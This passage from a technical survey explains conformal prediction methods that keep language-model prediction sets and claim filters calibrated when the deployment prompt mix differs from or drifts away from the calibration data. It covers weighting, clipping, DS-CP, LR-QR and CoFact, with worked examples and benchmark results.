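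By the same reasoning, the standard threshold wastes some information when r is known. The true weights average 1 over the calibration distribution, so a sample average of 1.025, as with the 210 medical prompts, means that the sample contains too many high-weight prompts. The standard method divides by the total weight, which is usually not the best way to use this information. Pournaderi proves that it is optimal only if the ratio is uncorrelated with whether the set covers the correct answer, and derives a corrected threshold with the smallest possible large-sample variance. In the two-topic example, the correction reduces the standard deviation from 1.61 to 1.58, the same as with the estimated shares. It also loses the finite-sample guarantee, so it is hard to recommend for so small a gain.

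The bootstrap, a common way to measure uncertainty, repeats a calculation on samples drawn with replacement from the data. If a team resamples the scores but keeps the weights fixed, it leaves out the uncertainty in the ratio. When the ratio is fitted on separate data, this generally understates the overall uncertainty and gives too little protection against low coverage. Pournaderi shows that the team should resample both the calibration prompts, with their scores, and the unlabelled prompts, and refit the weights each time. The team can then raise the nominal coverage level until the estimated risk of falling short of the target is acceptably small.

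A bootstrap can't reveal a systematic error, such as one caused by a classifier with the wrong form. To detect such errors, Pournaderi proposes comparing the weighted distribution of calibration scores with the distribution of scores in a small labelled sample from deployment. If the largest gap between the two distributions is greater than chance would explain, either the ratio is wrong or the scores have changed for reasons other than the prompt mix. The absence of such a gap is only weak evidence that the ratio is right, particularly when the deployment sample is small.

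### Two chances to be right

When the ratio is unknown, a useful finite-sample coverage guarantee requires some prior knowledge. Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022) prove this for numerical outcomes in *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*. If a method guarantees 90% coverage at a finite sample size for every possible covariate shift and every relationship between inputs and outcomes, its sets must contain any given value at least 90% of the time, however implausible that value is. If outcomes can be any real number, the sets then have infinite average length. The group-weighted method meets the requirement for prior knowledge by assuming that the ratio depends only on a known list of topics.

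Yang and colleagues settle for a guarantee in the limit of large samples and try to reach it quickly. Besides the weights, they fit an *outcome model* m̂(t, x), which predicts the probability that the score of the correct answer to prompt x is at most t. Their estimate of deployment coverage at threshold t is

(average of m̂(t, x) over the deployment prompts) + (average of ŵ(Xᵢ) × [1{Sᵢ ≤ t} − m̂(t, Xᵢ)] over the calibration prompts).

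Here Sᵢ is the score of calibration prompt i, and 1{Sᵢ ≤ t} is 1 if Sᵢ is at most t and 0 otherwise. The first average uses only the outcome model. The second corrects the model's errors using the labelled prompts, reweighted to match the deployment mix. The method picks the smallest t at which the sum of the two averages reaches 1 − α.

To find the error, write m for the true probability. On average over samples, the estimate is E_P[ŵ(m − m̂)] + E_P[r m̂], because averaging over deployment is the same as averaging over calibration with weights r. The true coverage is E_P[r m]. Subtracting gives

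error = E_P[(ŵ − r)(m − m̂)].

Each prompt's contribution to the estimate's bias is the error in its weight times the error in its predicted probability. If either error is zero for every prompt, the estimate is right on average, which is why statisticians call the method doubly robust.

Suppose a classifier gives the weights 0.625 and 2.5 from the earlier example. At the correct threshold of about 0.87, true coverage is 90%, but the estimate from these weights alone is 91.7%. An outcome model alone gives 93% if it is correct for general prompts but overestimates coverage on medical prompts by five points. The combined estimate is 93% − 0.2 × 2.5 × 5% = 90.5%, which is off by half a point, compared with 1.7 and 3 points for the separate estimates.

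Yang and colleagues compare this product of the two errors with the earlier result of Lei and Candès, whose error is of the order of the smaller of the two. The product is a real improvement when both errors are moderately small, but it offers little protection when both are large. It also can't make up for information missing from the features. In the drug-interaction example, an outcome model that uses only the topic predicts that the threshold covers 83% of medical prompts, which is right in calibration but wrong in deployment. The topic weights have the same limitation, so combining them with the outcome model does not help.

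For language models, the outcome model would predict whether the correct answer passes the threshold, perhaps from the prompt, the response and the agreement among repeated samples. Training it takes labelled prompts, which leaves fewer for calibration unless the team rotates which prompts are used for each. A team with a few hundred fact-checked responses may not have enough for both.

### Intervals for the ratio and rejection sampling

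The other approach is to set a threshold that works for every plausible value of the ratio. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) aims for a "probably approximately correct" guarantee, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration sample, the miss rate in deployment is at most α. This is stricter than the usual conformal guarantee, which averages over calibration samples.

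With a known ratio and a known maximum b, the method has two steps.

1. Keep each calibration prompt with probability r(x)/b and discard the rest. The prompts that remain are an ordinary, unweighted sample from the deployment mix. This is rejection sampling.
2. Count how many of the remaining prompts a threshold would miss, and use the binomial distribution to compute an upper limit on the miss rate that holds with probability 1 − δ. Choose the threshold with the smallest sets whose upper limit is at most α.

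The true ratio averages 1, so the first step keeps about n/b of the n calibration prompts, where b is the maximum ratio. With b = 30, 3,000 calibration prompts leave about 100. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence, the threshold may miss at most four of those 100, so the sets end up covering about 95% of deployment prompts on average. At the stricter confidence level that Park and colleagues used, δ = 10⁻⁵, the method needs at least 110 prompts after the first step. With only 100, it would have to return every possible answer even if the threshold missed none.

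Weighting usually wastes less data than rejection sampling. In the two-topic example the maximum ratio b is 3, so rejection sampling keeps all 200 medical prompts and about 133 of the 800 general ones, for a total of about 333. The effective sample size with weighting is 500. The large-sample n_eff is never below n/b, because 1 + χ² is the average ratio in deployment and can't exceed the maximum. Rejection sampling does, however, allow an exact binomial calculation.

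When the ratio is unknown, Park and colleagues replace each weight with an interval. They sort the prompts into ten bins by the classifier's output, count the prompts from each source in each bin, and use the counts to calculate lower and upper limits for the ratio. A candidate threshold must pass the test in the worst case, where each prompt that the set misses gets its highest plausible weight and each prompt that it covers gets its lowest. The guarantee accounts for the chance that either the intervals or the binomial limit is wrong, and it assumes that the two densities change little within each bin.

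The tests used images and a 10% limit on the miss rate. In one group of shifts, the calibration images came in six styles and the deployment images in a single style. In another, the deployment images had synthetic corruptions such as noise and blur. The table gives the average miss rate over 100 trials and, in brackets, the average number of labels per prediction set.

| Method | Sketches (345 classes) | Infographics (345 classes) | Corrupted photographs (1,000 classes) |
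|---|---|---|---|
| No correction for shift | 14.2% (13) | 36.3% (36) | 12.7% (9) |
| Weighted conformal, estimated ratio | 11.6% (19) | 11.4% (165) | 11.1% (67) |
| Rejection sampling, estimated ratio | 9.7% (28) | 8.5% (203) | 0% (1,000) |
| Rejection sampling, ratio intervals | 7.8% (40) | 7.8% (216) | 6.1% (36) |

Weighted conformal prediction with an estimated ratio removed most of the excess errors. Its average miss rate exceeded the 10% limit in five of the nine settings, but never by more than 1.6 points. The interval method stayed within the limit in all nine, with average miss rates between 4.9% and 7.8%, but it doubled the size of the sets on sketches.

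On the corrupted photographs, rejection sampling without intervals used raw odds as weights and returned all 1,000 labels. Park and colleagues think uncalibrated weights were probably the cause. A single enormous weight raises b, and the method then rejects nearly every prompt. Binning limits such extremes, and here the interval method produced smaller sets and fewer misses than weighted conformal prediction. These experiments used 20,000 or 50,000 labelled images for calibration, and most teams have far fewer fact-checked responses.

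Prompt Risk Control, by Zollo and colleagues, is one of two methods for language models that use the same idea. It helps a team choose among candidate system prompts, the standing instructions that precede each user's question. It computes an upper limit on the loss under each candidate and accepts only those whose limit is low enough. It uses rejection sampling to adapt the limit to a deployment mix for which the team has only unlabelled inputs.

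FactTest, by Nie and colleagues, decides whether the model should answer a question or decline, and limits how often the system answers questions the model would get wrong. Only questions the model gets wrong can calibrate this limit, which makes the shrinkage more severe. If the model gets 600 of 3,000 calibration questions wrong and the maximum ratio among them is again 30, about 20 remain. A 10% limit with 95% confidence needs at least 29, even if the system declines all of them.

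Ratio intervals account for chance error in estimating a ratio that stays the same. They would not protect a system whose prompts keep changing. This happened in the *CoFact* experiments, where baselines with a fixed ratio missed their target. The intervals also can't remove the dependence on b. If a rare kind of prompt has a ratio of 300 instead of 30, the same 3,000 prompts leave about ten, however precisely the team knows the ratio.

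## Methods that limit or avoid extreme weights

A few very large weights can leave a calibration sample with a small n_eff, and a domain classifier estimates these weights least accurately. The simplest remedy is to make the weights more equal before computing the threshold. Clipping replaces every weight above a cap B with B. Flattening raises every weight to a power η between 0 and 1. Both usually make the threshold less variable, but they add bias because the reweighted calibration prompts no longer match the deployment mix.

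The table shows the trade for the two-topic sample of 800 general and 200 medical prompts.

| Weights | General, medical | n_eff | Coverage in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ratio | 0.5, 3 | 500 | 90% |
| Clipped at 2 | 0.5, 2 | 640 | 88% |
| Flattened with η = 1/2 | 0.71, 1.73 | 832 | 84% |
| Clipped at 1 | 0.5, 1 | 900 | 82% |
| No weighting | 1, 1 | 1,000 | 70% |

With the exact ratio, coverage has a standard deviation of only 1.6 points here, so clipping and flattening the weights do more harm than good. They are more useful when the shift is large. For the Gaussian embeddings, flattened weights are the exact weights for a smaller shift, with the mean moved by ηδ instead of δ. With a shift of 0.1 in each of 384 dimensions, taking the square root of the weights (η = 1/2) raises the effective size of 2,000 calibration prompts from about 43 to about 770, but corrects for only half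 of the shift.

Flattening changes every weight, while clipping leaves the weights below the cap alone. That makes the bias from clipping easier to measure.

### Measuring and correcting the bias from clipping

Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, define the clipping bias as

Δ_B = E_P[max(r(X) − B, 0)].

Δ_B is the amount by which a cap of B lowers the average weight. Clipping the exact ratio r at B lowers coverage by at most Δ_B. Because r averages 1 over the calibration distribution P, Δ_B equals one minus the average clipped weight, so a team can estimate it from unlabelled calibration prompts. With a cap of 1, Δ_B equals the total variation distance between the calibration and deployment distributions.

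A moderate cap can remove most of the variance while adding little bias. In one of Wang and Goel's examples, the input x is uniform between 0 and 1 in calibration and the ratio is 1/(2√x). The average squared ratio is infinite, so n_eff/n approaches zero as n grows. Capping the ratio at B introduces a bias of only 1/(4B). A cap of 25 therefore reduces coverage by at most one percentage point and gives an n_eff of about 44% of n.

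Clipping works best when the extreme weights belong to a small part of deployment. Suppose 5% of deployment prompts concern a narrow topic that makes up 0.01% of the calibration distribution, so each prompt on that topic has a weight of 500. About one in ten calibration sets of 1,000 prompts contains such a prompt. That prompt then has a third of the total weight, and if its score is low, the threshold for new prompts on other topics covers only about 85% of them. Capping weights at 20 cuts the prompt's share to 2% and restores coverage of other topics to about 90%. The bias from clipping is at most 4.8 percentage points, because the narrow topic is only 5% of deployment prompts.

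The cap does not help when the rare prompts make up most of deployment. In the sample with 990 general and 10 medical prompts, capping the medical weight at 20, instead of using the exact value of 60, triples n_eff from 28 to 87 but adds no medical prompts. The threshold for a medical prompt is then usually the eighth smallest of the ten medical scores instead of the largest, so average coverage falls from about 94.5% to about 84%, and its standard deviation rises from 5 points to about 8.

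Wang and Goel correct for the bias by raising the coverage target by the estimated Δ_B plus an allowance for estimation error. This protects against the worst case, in which the prediction sets miss every prompt whose weight the cap reduced. At a 90% target, the bias and the allowance must total less than 10 percentage points, or the threshold becomes infinite. This rules out a cap of 2 in the two-topic example, where Δ_B is 20 points even though clipping lowers coverage by only 2. With a cap of 2.8, Δ_B is 4 points. Raising the target to 94% then gives coverage of about 94%, although clipping alone would have lowered coverage by only 0.3 points.

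They also apply the cap while fitting the ratio, rather than afterwards. Least-squares importance fitting minimises an expression that includes the average squared weight, which a few huge weights make unstable. Fitting without a cap can therefore distort the smaller weights too, and later clipping does not correct them. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* clipped its random forests' probabilities only after fitting. However, fitting with a cap makes the optimisation non-convex, even for linear functions, so a solver may not find the best fit.

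If the chosen class of functions contains the true ratio, Wang and Goel's guarantee holds with high probability for the one calibration sample a team has. Coverage is at least the target and exceeds it by at most 2Δ_B plus a multiple of the estimation error ε. The theorem explains why clipping can work, but the sample sizes it requires are impractically large, even though they depend on B and not on how heavy the tail of the true ratio is. The bound on the number of unlabelled calibration prompts grows as B⁴/ε⁴, which is a trillion for B = 10 and ε = 0.01, before constants.

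Their test used wildlife photographs of 182 species, with 20 camera locations for calibration, 20 new locations for deployment, and a coverage target of 80%. Over 30 trials, unweighted conformal prediction averaged well below the target. Ordinary weighting and clipped weighting both averaged close to it, and coverage varied least between trials with clipping. With caps of 40 and 80, however, coverage fell significantly below the target. The calibration locations came from the same data split that Wang and Goel used to fit the classifier, so part of the unweighted shortfall may come from lower scores on familiar images.

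The choice of the cap B therefore matters, but ordinary cross-validation is unreliable for choosing it because the validation loss varies as erratically as the weights do. Wang and Goel suggest choosing the B that minimizes the fitting loss plus a penalty that grows with B.

### Replacing the new prompt's weight

Even after the calibration weights are clipped, an extreme weight on the new prompt can make the threshold infinite. If the calibration weights sum to 1,000 and the new prompt has a weight of 200, the test-point mass is 200/1,200, or about 17%. This exceeds the 10% error rate allowed by a 90% target, so the threshold is infinite and the system returns every possible answer.

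Lin and colleagues designed Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction (DS-CP) to avoid this. The method embeds the prompts, trains a domain classifier on the embeddings and converts its odds into weights ŵᵢ, in the steps described earlier. It then replaces the new prompt's weight with a number λ that depends only on the calibration prompts:

- calibration score i gets mass πᵢ = ŵᵢ/(Σŵⱼ + λ);
- the infinite score gets mass λ/(Σŵⱼ + λ).

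The default λ is the largest calibration weight. If that weight is 30 in the example, the test-point mass falls from 17% to 3% and the threshold is finite. But if the weight of 200 was accurate, the infinite threshold correctly indicated that the calibration sample contained very little like the new prompt, and DS-CP returns a smaller set by discarding that information.

DS-CP adapts only to the deployment mix as a whole, because it gives every new prompt the same threshold regardless of how closely that prompt resembles the calibration prompts.

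With the default λ, the test-point mass lies between 1/(n_eff + 1) and 1/(√n_eff + 1). Let S be the sum of the weights, Q the sum of their squares and M the largest weight. The test-point mass is M/(S + M) = 1/(S/M + 1). No weight exceeds M, so Q is at most MS, and n_eff = S²/Q is at least S/M. Q is also at least M², so n_eff is at most (S/M)². S/M therefore lies between √n_eff and n_eff, which gives the bounds on the mass.

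At a 90% target, the threshold is finite only if the test-point mass is at most 10%. DS-CP therefore returns every answer when n_eff is below 9 and never does when it is 81 or more. Between these values, whether it does depends on the largest weight. In the sample with ten medical prompts, n_eff is 28 and the test-point mass is 5.7%, so the threshold is finite.

### The coverage bounds for DS-CP

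Lin and colleagues prove a lower bound on coverage for any λ at least as large as every calibration weight, assuming that the scores are independent once the embeddings are known:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 Σ E[πᵢ · TV(Zᵢ, Z)].

Here TV(Zᵢ, Z) is the total variation distance between the score distributions at the embeddings of calibration prompt i and the new prompt. If no two scores are equal, coverage also exceeds the target by at most the test-point mass plus the same penalty.

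The penalty remains even when the ratio is exact, so the bound guarantees only 42% coverage in the two-topic example. The proof swaps each calibration score with the new one and adds up how much each swap changes the score distribution. Unlike the original proof for weighted conformal prediction, it doesn't use the fact that these changes cancel on average when the weights are correct.

When the ratio is exact, a simpler argument gives a much better bound than the published one. Increasing the test point's mass can only raise the threshold, so the DS-CP threshold is at least as high as the exact weighted threshold whenever λ is at least r(x). Coverage can fall below the target only because of new prompts whose ratio exceeds that of every calibration prompt, and the loss is at most the probability of drawing such a prompt. In the two-topic example, that probability is zero as long as the calibration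 sample includes a medical prompt, so the 90% guarantee still holds. The published bound is useful mainly when the weights are wrong, because it holds for any weights.

The method's penalty is easier to interpret if the score distributions at any two embeddings z and z′ differ by at most L·d(z, z′), where d is the distance between the embeddings. This smoothness condition formalizes the idea that prompts with similar meanings should be about equally hard for the model. Under this condition, the penalty is at most 2L times the average distance from the new prompt to the calibration prompts, weighted by their masses πᵢ.

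The condition rarely gives a useful number. No one knows L for a given model and encoder, and two questions with nearly the same wording can differ greatly in difficulty. The average distance also stays large when deployment prompts are varied, because even exact weights only make the calibration prompts resemble a random draw from deployment, and two random deployment prompts are usually far apart.

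### The test on 272 pairs of subjects

Lin and colleagues tested DS-CP on the 272 ordered pairs of MMLU subjects, using 16 open models for which unweighted conformal prediction often missed its 90% coverage target. The models came from nine families, including Llama 2, Falcon, Qwen and Yi. For every model, DS-CP had higher median coverage across the pairs than the unweighted method, and fewer pairs had coverage far below 90%. Its prediction sets were modestly larger. The results were similar with a different nonconformity score, which sums the probabilities of the options the model ranks above the correct one.

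The method takes little compute. The domain classifier had 50 trees, each at most three levels deep, and the whole experiment ran on a laptop using saved model outputs. Lin and colleagues did not tune the classifier for individual pairs.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the weights. When all the calibration prompts come from one subject and all the deployment prompts from another, the two sets may not overlap, and then no finite density ratio exists. The shallow classifier still produces finite odds, but they measure how much a calibration question resembles the new subject. Giving more weight to the most similar questions may well be sensible, but the theorem for exact weights does not apply.

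The default λ, which equals the largest weight, also hides this lack of overlap. Suppose each of 590 calibration prompts has a weight of 0.01 because the classifier can easily tell that none of them came from deployment. The first version of the paper set λ to 1, which gives a test-point mass of 14.5%, so the system returns every option. With the default λ, the test-point mass is 0.2% and the threshold is almost the same as without weights. Multiplying all the weights by a constant no longer changes the result, so a low average weight can't make the sets larger. However, the coverage theorem doesn't apply to a fixed λ of 1 when any calibration weight exceeds 1.

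Part of the higher coverage comes from λ alone. With an n_eff of 100, the test-point mass can be as high as 9%, which would move the threshold from the 90th to the 99th percentile of the weighted calibration scores. That would raise coverage even if the weights were unrelated to the shift.

In an ablation, Lin and colleagues varied λ from zero to five times the largest calibration weight. Coverage rose or stayed the same as λ increased. It could fall short on pairs with a large shift when λ was below the default, so the weights alone were not always enough. Raising λ above the default made the sets grow quickly but improved coverage little. Lin and colleagues conclude that the default gives the best balance between coverage and set size across models.

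Coverage was similar across encoders and classifiers, but this does not show that the estimated ratios were accurate. Coverage would also change little if λ were responsible for most of the gain.

To check whether DS-CP simply enlarges every set, Lin and colleagues plotted its coverage against that of the unweighted method for each pair of subjects. Coverage rose most where the unweighted method fell furthest short and changed little where it was already adequate.

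This is evidence of adaptation, but a uniform increase in the threshold can produce a similar pattern, because coverage has the most room to rise where it is lowest. In the two-topic example, raising a single threshold from 0.60 to 0.70 increases coverage of medical prompts from 50% to 62.5% and leaves general prompts at 100%. The main comparison was with unweighted conformal prediction at the same 90% target, and any method that enlarges the sets can achieve higher coverage than that baseline. A stronger test would compare DS-CP with the unweighted method at a higher target, chosen to give the same average set size.

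The results also cover only multiple-choice questions and older models. Lin and colleagues note that open-ended answers would need different nonconformity scores and measures of set size. Claim filtering provides such a score, but its factuality scores may be affected differently by a change of subject.

### Quantile regression without an estimated ratio

DS-CP still depends on a domain classifier. *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) introduces LR-QR, a method that learns a prompt-dependent threshold h(x) without first estimating the density ratio. LR-QR builds on quantile regression, which fits a function to a chosen quantile of the scores.

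Quantile regression minimises the pinball loss. For a 90% target, this loss is 0.9 times the gap when the score is above the threshold and 0.1 times the gap when the score is below it. The best single threshold under this loss is the 90% quantile. With a class of functions closed under addition and scaling, the best function h satisfies

E_P[g(X) × (1{S ≤ h(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0

for every function g in the class, where 1{S ≤ h(X)} is 1 if the threshold covers the correct answer and 0 otherwise. If the class contains r, we can set g = r. The average over calibration prompts then becomes an average over deployment prompts, and coverage in deployment is exactly 1 − α. The team only has to choose a class that contains r and never has to find r itself.

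In the two-topic example, a class with one value per topic contains r, and quantile regression over that class gives the separate thresholds of 0.54 and 0.92 for the two topics. The class of constant functions does not contain r and gives the unweighted threshold of 0.60. Larger classes are more likely to contain r but need more labelled prompts to avoid overfitting.

LR-QR uses unlabelled prompts to guide the choice within a large class. It minimises

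E_P[pinball loss of h] + ρ(β²E_P[h(X)²] − 2βE_Q[h(X)])

over the function h and a scaling factor β, where ρ sets the strength of the second part and Q is the deployment distribution. The second part equals ρ times the average squared difference between βh and r, apart from a term that doesn't depend on h or β. The unknown ratio drops out as it does in least-squares importance fitting. As Joshi and colleagues explain, ρ = 0 gives ordinary quantile regression, while a very large ρ makes the threshold function proportional to the closest approximation of r in the class.

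Making the threshold resemble the density ratio raises it for prompts that are more common in deployment and lowers it for prompts that are less common, although the ratio does not measure how hard a prompt is. In the two-topic example, ρ = 0.01 changes coverage from 90% on both topics to about 88% on general prompts and 94% on medical ones, which gives about 92% over the deployment mix. With exact averages and a class that contains r, deployment coverage is never below the target, and the excess is 2ρβ times the average squared difference between βh and r.

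For finite samples, Joshi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, coverage is at least

1 − α + 2ρβE_P[(r_H − βh)²] − (sampling error) − (1 − α)E_P|r − r_H|,

where r_H is the closest approximation to r in the class. The sampling error shrinks as the team collects more labelled and unlabelled prompts. The last term does not shrink, and it closely resembles Lei and Candès's penalty for errors in an estimated ratio. LR-QR avoids estimating r, but this guarantee is useful only if some function in the class is close to r.

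This condition is hard to meet with linear functions of an embedding. For the Gaussian embeddings with a shift of 0.1 in each of 384 dimensions, the best linear function accounts for only 8% of the ratio's variance. LR-QR could still do well if the class can approximate the 90% quantile of the scores for each prompt, because a threshold that gives 90% coverage for every prompt also gives 90% coverage under any covariate shift.

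The method needs labelled calibration prompts, more unlabelled prompts from the same source, and unlabelled deployment prompts. In theory, ρ should be larger when unlabelled prompts are plentiful relative to labelled ones. In the experiments, Joshi and colleagues tried ten values, from the theoretical optimum down to a tenth of it. They chose among them by checking how closely the fitted function met the conditions for a minimum on held-out data, which requires no deployment labels.

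The evaluation used microscope images of cells from 14 laboratory experiments. Each experiment in turn served as the deployment data, and the other 13 were used for calibration. The table gives the average absolute difference between coverage and the 90% target.

| Method | Average distance from the target |
|---|---|
| LR-QR | 1.6 points |
| Doubly robust method of Yang and colleagues | 2.6 points |
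| Weighted conformal prediction | 4.0 points |
| Protection against a worst-case shift | 5.3 points |
| Unweighted conformal prediction | 5.4 points |

LR-QR produced sets about as large as those from the other methods, so it did not reach the target just by returning more labels.

In a second test, Joshi and colleagues predicted crime rates from 127 features of American communities. They split the communities at the median share of a racial group, calibrated on the lower half and tested on the upper half. LR-QR again came closer to the target coverage overall. But the two halves do not overlap on the feature that defines the split, so the density ratio is undefined and the guarantees of weighted conformal prediction and LR-QR do not apply.

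Joshi and colleagues report that LR-QR also outperformed existing methods on MMLU questions, the test most relevant to language models. Like the DS-CP results, this does not show how the method would perform on long answers.

Wang and Goel included LR-QR in their test on wildlife photographs. Its coverage met the 80% target on average but varied more between trials than coverage with clipped weights did. Each method did best in the paper that introduced it, so these tests do not show which would work better on prompts.

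*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* also uses quantile regression. A team chooses features of the prompt and response in advance, and the guarantee covers every reweighting that is a linear combination of those features. The regression includes a placeholder for the new prompt's unknown score, so the guarantee holds for finite samples and requires no deployment prompts or estimated ratio. In a test on 8,516 biographies written by GPT-3.5-Turbo, the method used a threshold to filter claims and was allowed to leave up to three false ones in each biography. With a single threshold, the error rate depended on how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. A threshold that varied with the prompt kept the error rate close to the target in every popularity group by retaining more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones. A language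 model checked the claims against Wikipedia passages, so these error rates depend partly on its judgements. The guarantee no longer applies if the deployment mix changes in a way that the chosen features do not capture, such as a shift towards harder questions within a topic.

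## Prompt streams whose mix keeps changing

A density ratio estimated once from a log of deployment prompts is accurate only while traffic resembles that log, and real traffic often changes. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected a million conversations from people who agreed to share their chats in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) analyses WildChat data and finds that topic shares change substantially over time. The mix can also change abruptly. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) examines a later release of the same collection, in which traffic that looks automated rises sharply after September 2024. Ten prompt templates account for over 15% of conversations in that release.

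Suppose the team in the two-topic example estimates its ratio when 60% of prompts are medical, which gives a threshold of about 0.87. If the medical share then alternates weekly between 20% and 100%, coverage alternates between 97% and 83%. A threshold adjusted to each week's mix would alternate between 0.60 and 0.92 and cover 90% of prompts every week.

The fixed threshold still covers 90% of prompts on average. With any fixed threshold, average coverage over a stream equals coverage on the stream's average mix. Average coverage alone therefore can't show whether a method follows changes in the mix.

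How a team can adapt to a changing mix of prompts depends on whether it ever learns which answers were correct. The team can run tests on each answer from a coding assistant, but it may never learn whether a chatbot's answers to factual questions were correct.

### CoFact: new weights every round, without feedback

*CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) filters claims when the only labels are those of the original n calibration responses. It re-estimates the density ratio each time a prompt arrives. The estimate is log-linear, meaning that the logarithm of the ratio is a weighted sum of features:

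r̂ₜ(x) = exp(−θₜ·φ(x)).

Here x is the prompt together with the model's response, φ(x) is a list of features, and θₜ contains the parameters for round t. This is the ratio implied by a logistic domain classifier whose parameters change over time.

It is hard to decide how much history to use. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting to Continuous Covariate Shift via Online Density Ratio Estimation*, note that one round has too little data for a stable estimate, while the full history includes mixes that may no longer exist. They run several estimators at once, each using a different length of history, and combine them. CoFact adapts this method to set a threshold.

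1. A prompt arrives, the model responds and the system splits the response into claims.
2. The estimators have lifetimes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, in rounds. Any estimator whose lifetime has ended restarts from the current combined parameters. A stream of 2,000 rounds needs only about 11 estimators.
3. The system averages the estimators' parameters, with more weight on those that have performed better since their last restart. The result is θₜ.
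4. It uses θₜ to compute a weight for each calibration response and for the new response, finds the weighted threshold and deletes the claims that score below it.
5. Each estimator then takes one step of an online version of Newton's method. The step reduces the log loss of a classifier that separates the calibration responses from the new one.

Zhang and colleagues tested the pool of estimators on a task where the mix switched back and forth at regular intervals. The combination gave the most weight to the estimator whose lifetime matched the interval. The right amount of history depends on the kind of shift. On one of their benchmark datasets, a classifier reweighted using all past data had an error rate of 3.6% under a slow, steady shift, compared with 4.6% using the pool. Under abrupt random switches, the error rate was 3.9% with the pool and 5.3% with all past data.

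### A bound on the average error

CoFact's theorem concerns the share of rounds in which the filtered response still contains a false claim. Its proof shows that, with high probability, this share differs from α by at most a constant times

max{(V/T)^(1/3), T^(−1/2)} + n^(−1/2),

apart from logarithmic factors. T is the number of rounds. V is the total movement of the mix, which adds up the change from each round to the next. One complete replacement of the mix contributes 2 to V. The theorem as printed has an exponent of 2/3 instead of 1/3, which would be a much stronger result, but the proof supports only 1/3. Zhang and colleagues obtained the same (V/T)^(1/3) rate for retraining a classifier, and give evidence that it could hardly be improved even if the labels arrived after each prediction.

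If V grows more slowly than T, the bound shrinks to zero over a long stream with many calibration responses, but it does so slowly. When the mix changes gradually into a completely different one over 2,000 rounds, V/T is 0.001 and the first term is 0.1. Before constants, that is ten percentage points, which equals the whole error allowance at a 90% target. If the mix switches every 45 rounds, the term can reach 0.35.

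The theorem needs several assumptions:

- Every change is a covariate shift, and the density ratio never exceeds a fixed limit.
- The true ratio is log-linear in the chosen features in every round.
- After an initial period, the average estimated weight over the calibration distribution stays above some positive number.

Even then, the bound applies only to average coverage over the whole stream. A system that covers 80% of prompts one month and 100% the next averages 90%. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may not hold over shorter periods.

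### Results on simulated shifts

CoFact's first two tests used MedLFQA, a set of medical questions with long answers, and WikiData, the short biographies described in the previous section. In both, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the responses and GPT-4o split them into claims. A language model judged the medical claims by comparing them with reference answers.

Hu and colleagues put half of each dataset in the calibration set and drew 2,000 test responses from the other half, changing the sampling probabilities over time. The medical stream moved towards longer responses and the biography stream towards people with less-viewed Wikipedia pages. The probabilities changed linearly, as a square wave, as a sine wave or through random switches. The target coverage was 90%.

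The table compares CoFact with four alternatives. Unweighted filtering is the method of Mohri and Hashimoto, and the prompt-dependent threshold comes from *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*. The other two use ordinary weighted conformal prediction with one fixed ratio, fitted either to the first 500 test prompts or to all of them. A live system couldn't fit the ratio to all the test prompts, because it wouldn't have the future ones yet. Each cell gives average coverage over five runs, followed by the share of claims kept.

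| Method | Medical, gradual shift | Medical, constant shift | Biographies, gradual shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 81.1% (91%) | – | 88.4% (78%) |
| Prompt-dependent threshold | 94.0% (39%) | – | 72.4% (91%) |
| Fixed ratio, first 500 prompts | 81.9% (90%) | 84.2% (88%) | 88.4% (78%) |
| Fixed ratio, all test prompts | 84.9% (86%) | 85.9% (86%) | 89.5% (77%) |
| CoFact | 89.5% (72%) | 90.4% (71%) | 89.6% (75%) |

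CoFact came close to the target in every column, and its results under the other three patterns were almost the same. To do so on the medical answers, it kept about a fifth fewer claims than the unweighted filter. On the biographies, there was little shortfall to correct, and a fixed ratio fitted to all the test prompts did as well as CoFact.

Most of CoFact's lead on the medical data seems to come from better or more cautious weights, not from following changes in the mix. When the mix kept changing, CoFact's coverage was 4.6 points above the 84.9% reached by a baseline whose ratio was fitted to all the test prompts. Its lead over the same baseline was still 4.5 points under a constant shift (middle column), where there are no changes to follow. A fixed threshold can also reach the target on average if its ratio is right for the average mix, so the baseline probably fell short because it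 estimated the ratio badly.

The simulation also favoured CoFact's estimator. Hu and colleagues drew each test response with a probability proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of features. For the medical answers, the features were prompt length, response length, two statistics of the model's log-probabilities and the source dataset. For the biographies, they were powers of the page-view count. The shifts were therefore log-linear in these features, which satisfies the theorem's assumption if φ captures them.

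Real shifts need not follow a log-linear ratio. If φ contains only prompt length, for instance, such a ratio can only rise or fall steadily with length, so it can't represent a month in which medium-length prompts become more common and short and long ones become rarer.

CoFact's coverage on the medical answers also varied more between runs than unweighted filtering's did, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points under the gradual shift compared with 1.4. Using fewer calibration responses did not lower coverage, but the filter kept fewer claims. With about 240 responses, coverage was 92% and the filter kept only 61% of claims.

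### Results on real prompts

Hu and colleagues also built WildChat+, a benchmark with timestamped prompts from real users. They used GPT-4o-mini to select WildChat prompts answerable from Wikipedia. GPT-4o then named relevant articles, and an automated procedure checked the claims in each response against those articles. Because this checking is expensive, they annotated a random sample of 1,450 prompts. They calibrated on the earlier half and tested on the later half.

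Unweighted filtering stayed below 90% coverage for most of the test period. CoFact also fell short during the first 50 rounds, when it had few deployment prompts to learn from, and came close to the target only after about round 150. The prompt-dependent threshold kept more claims but had much lower coverage.

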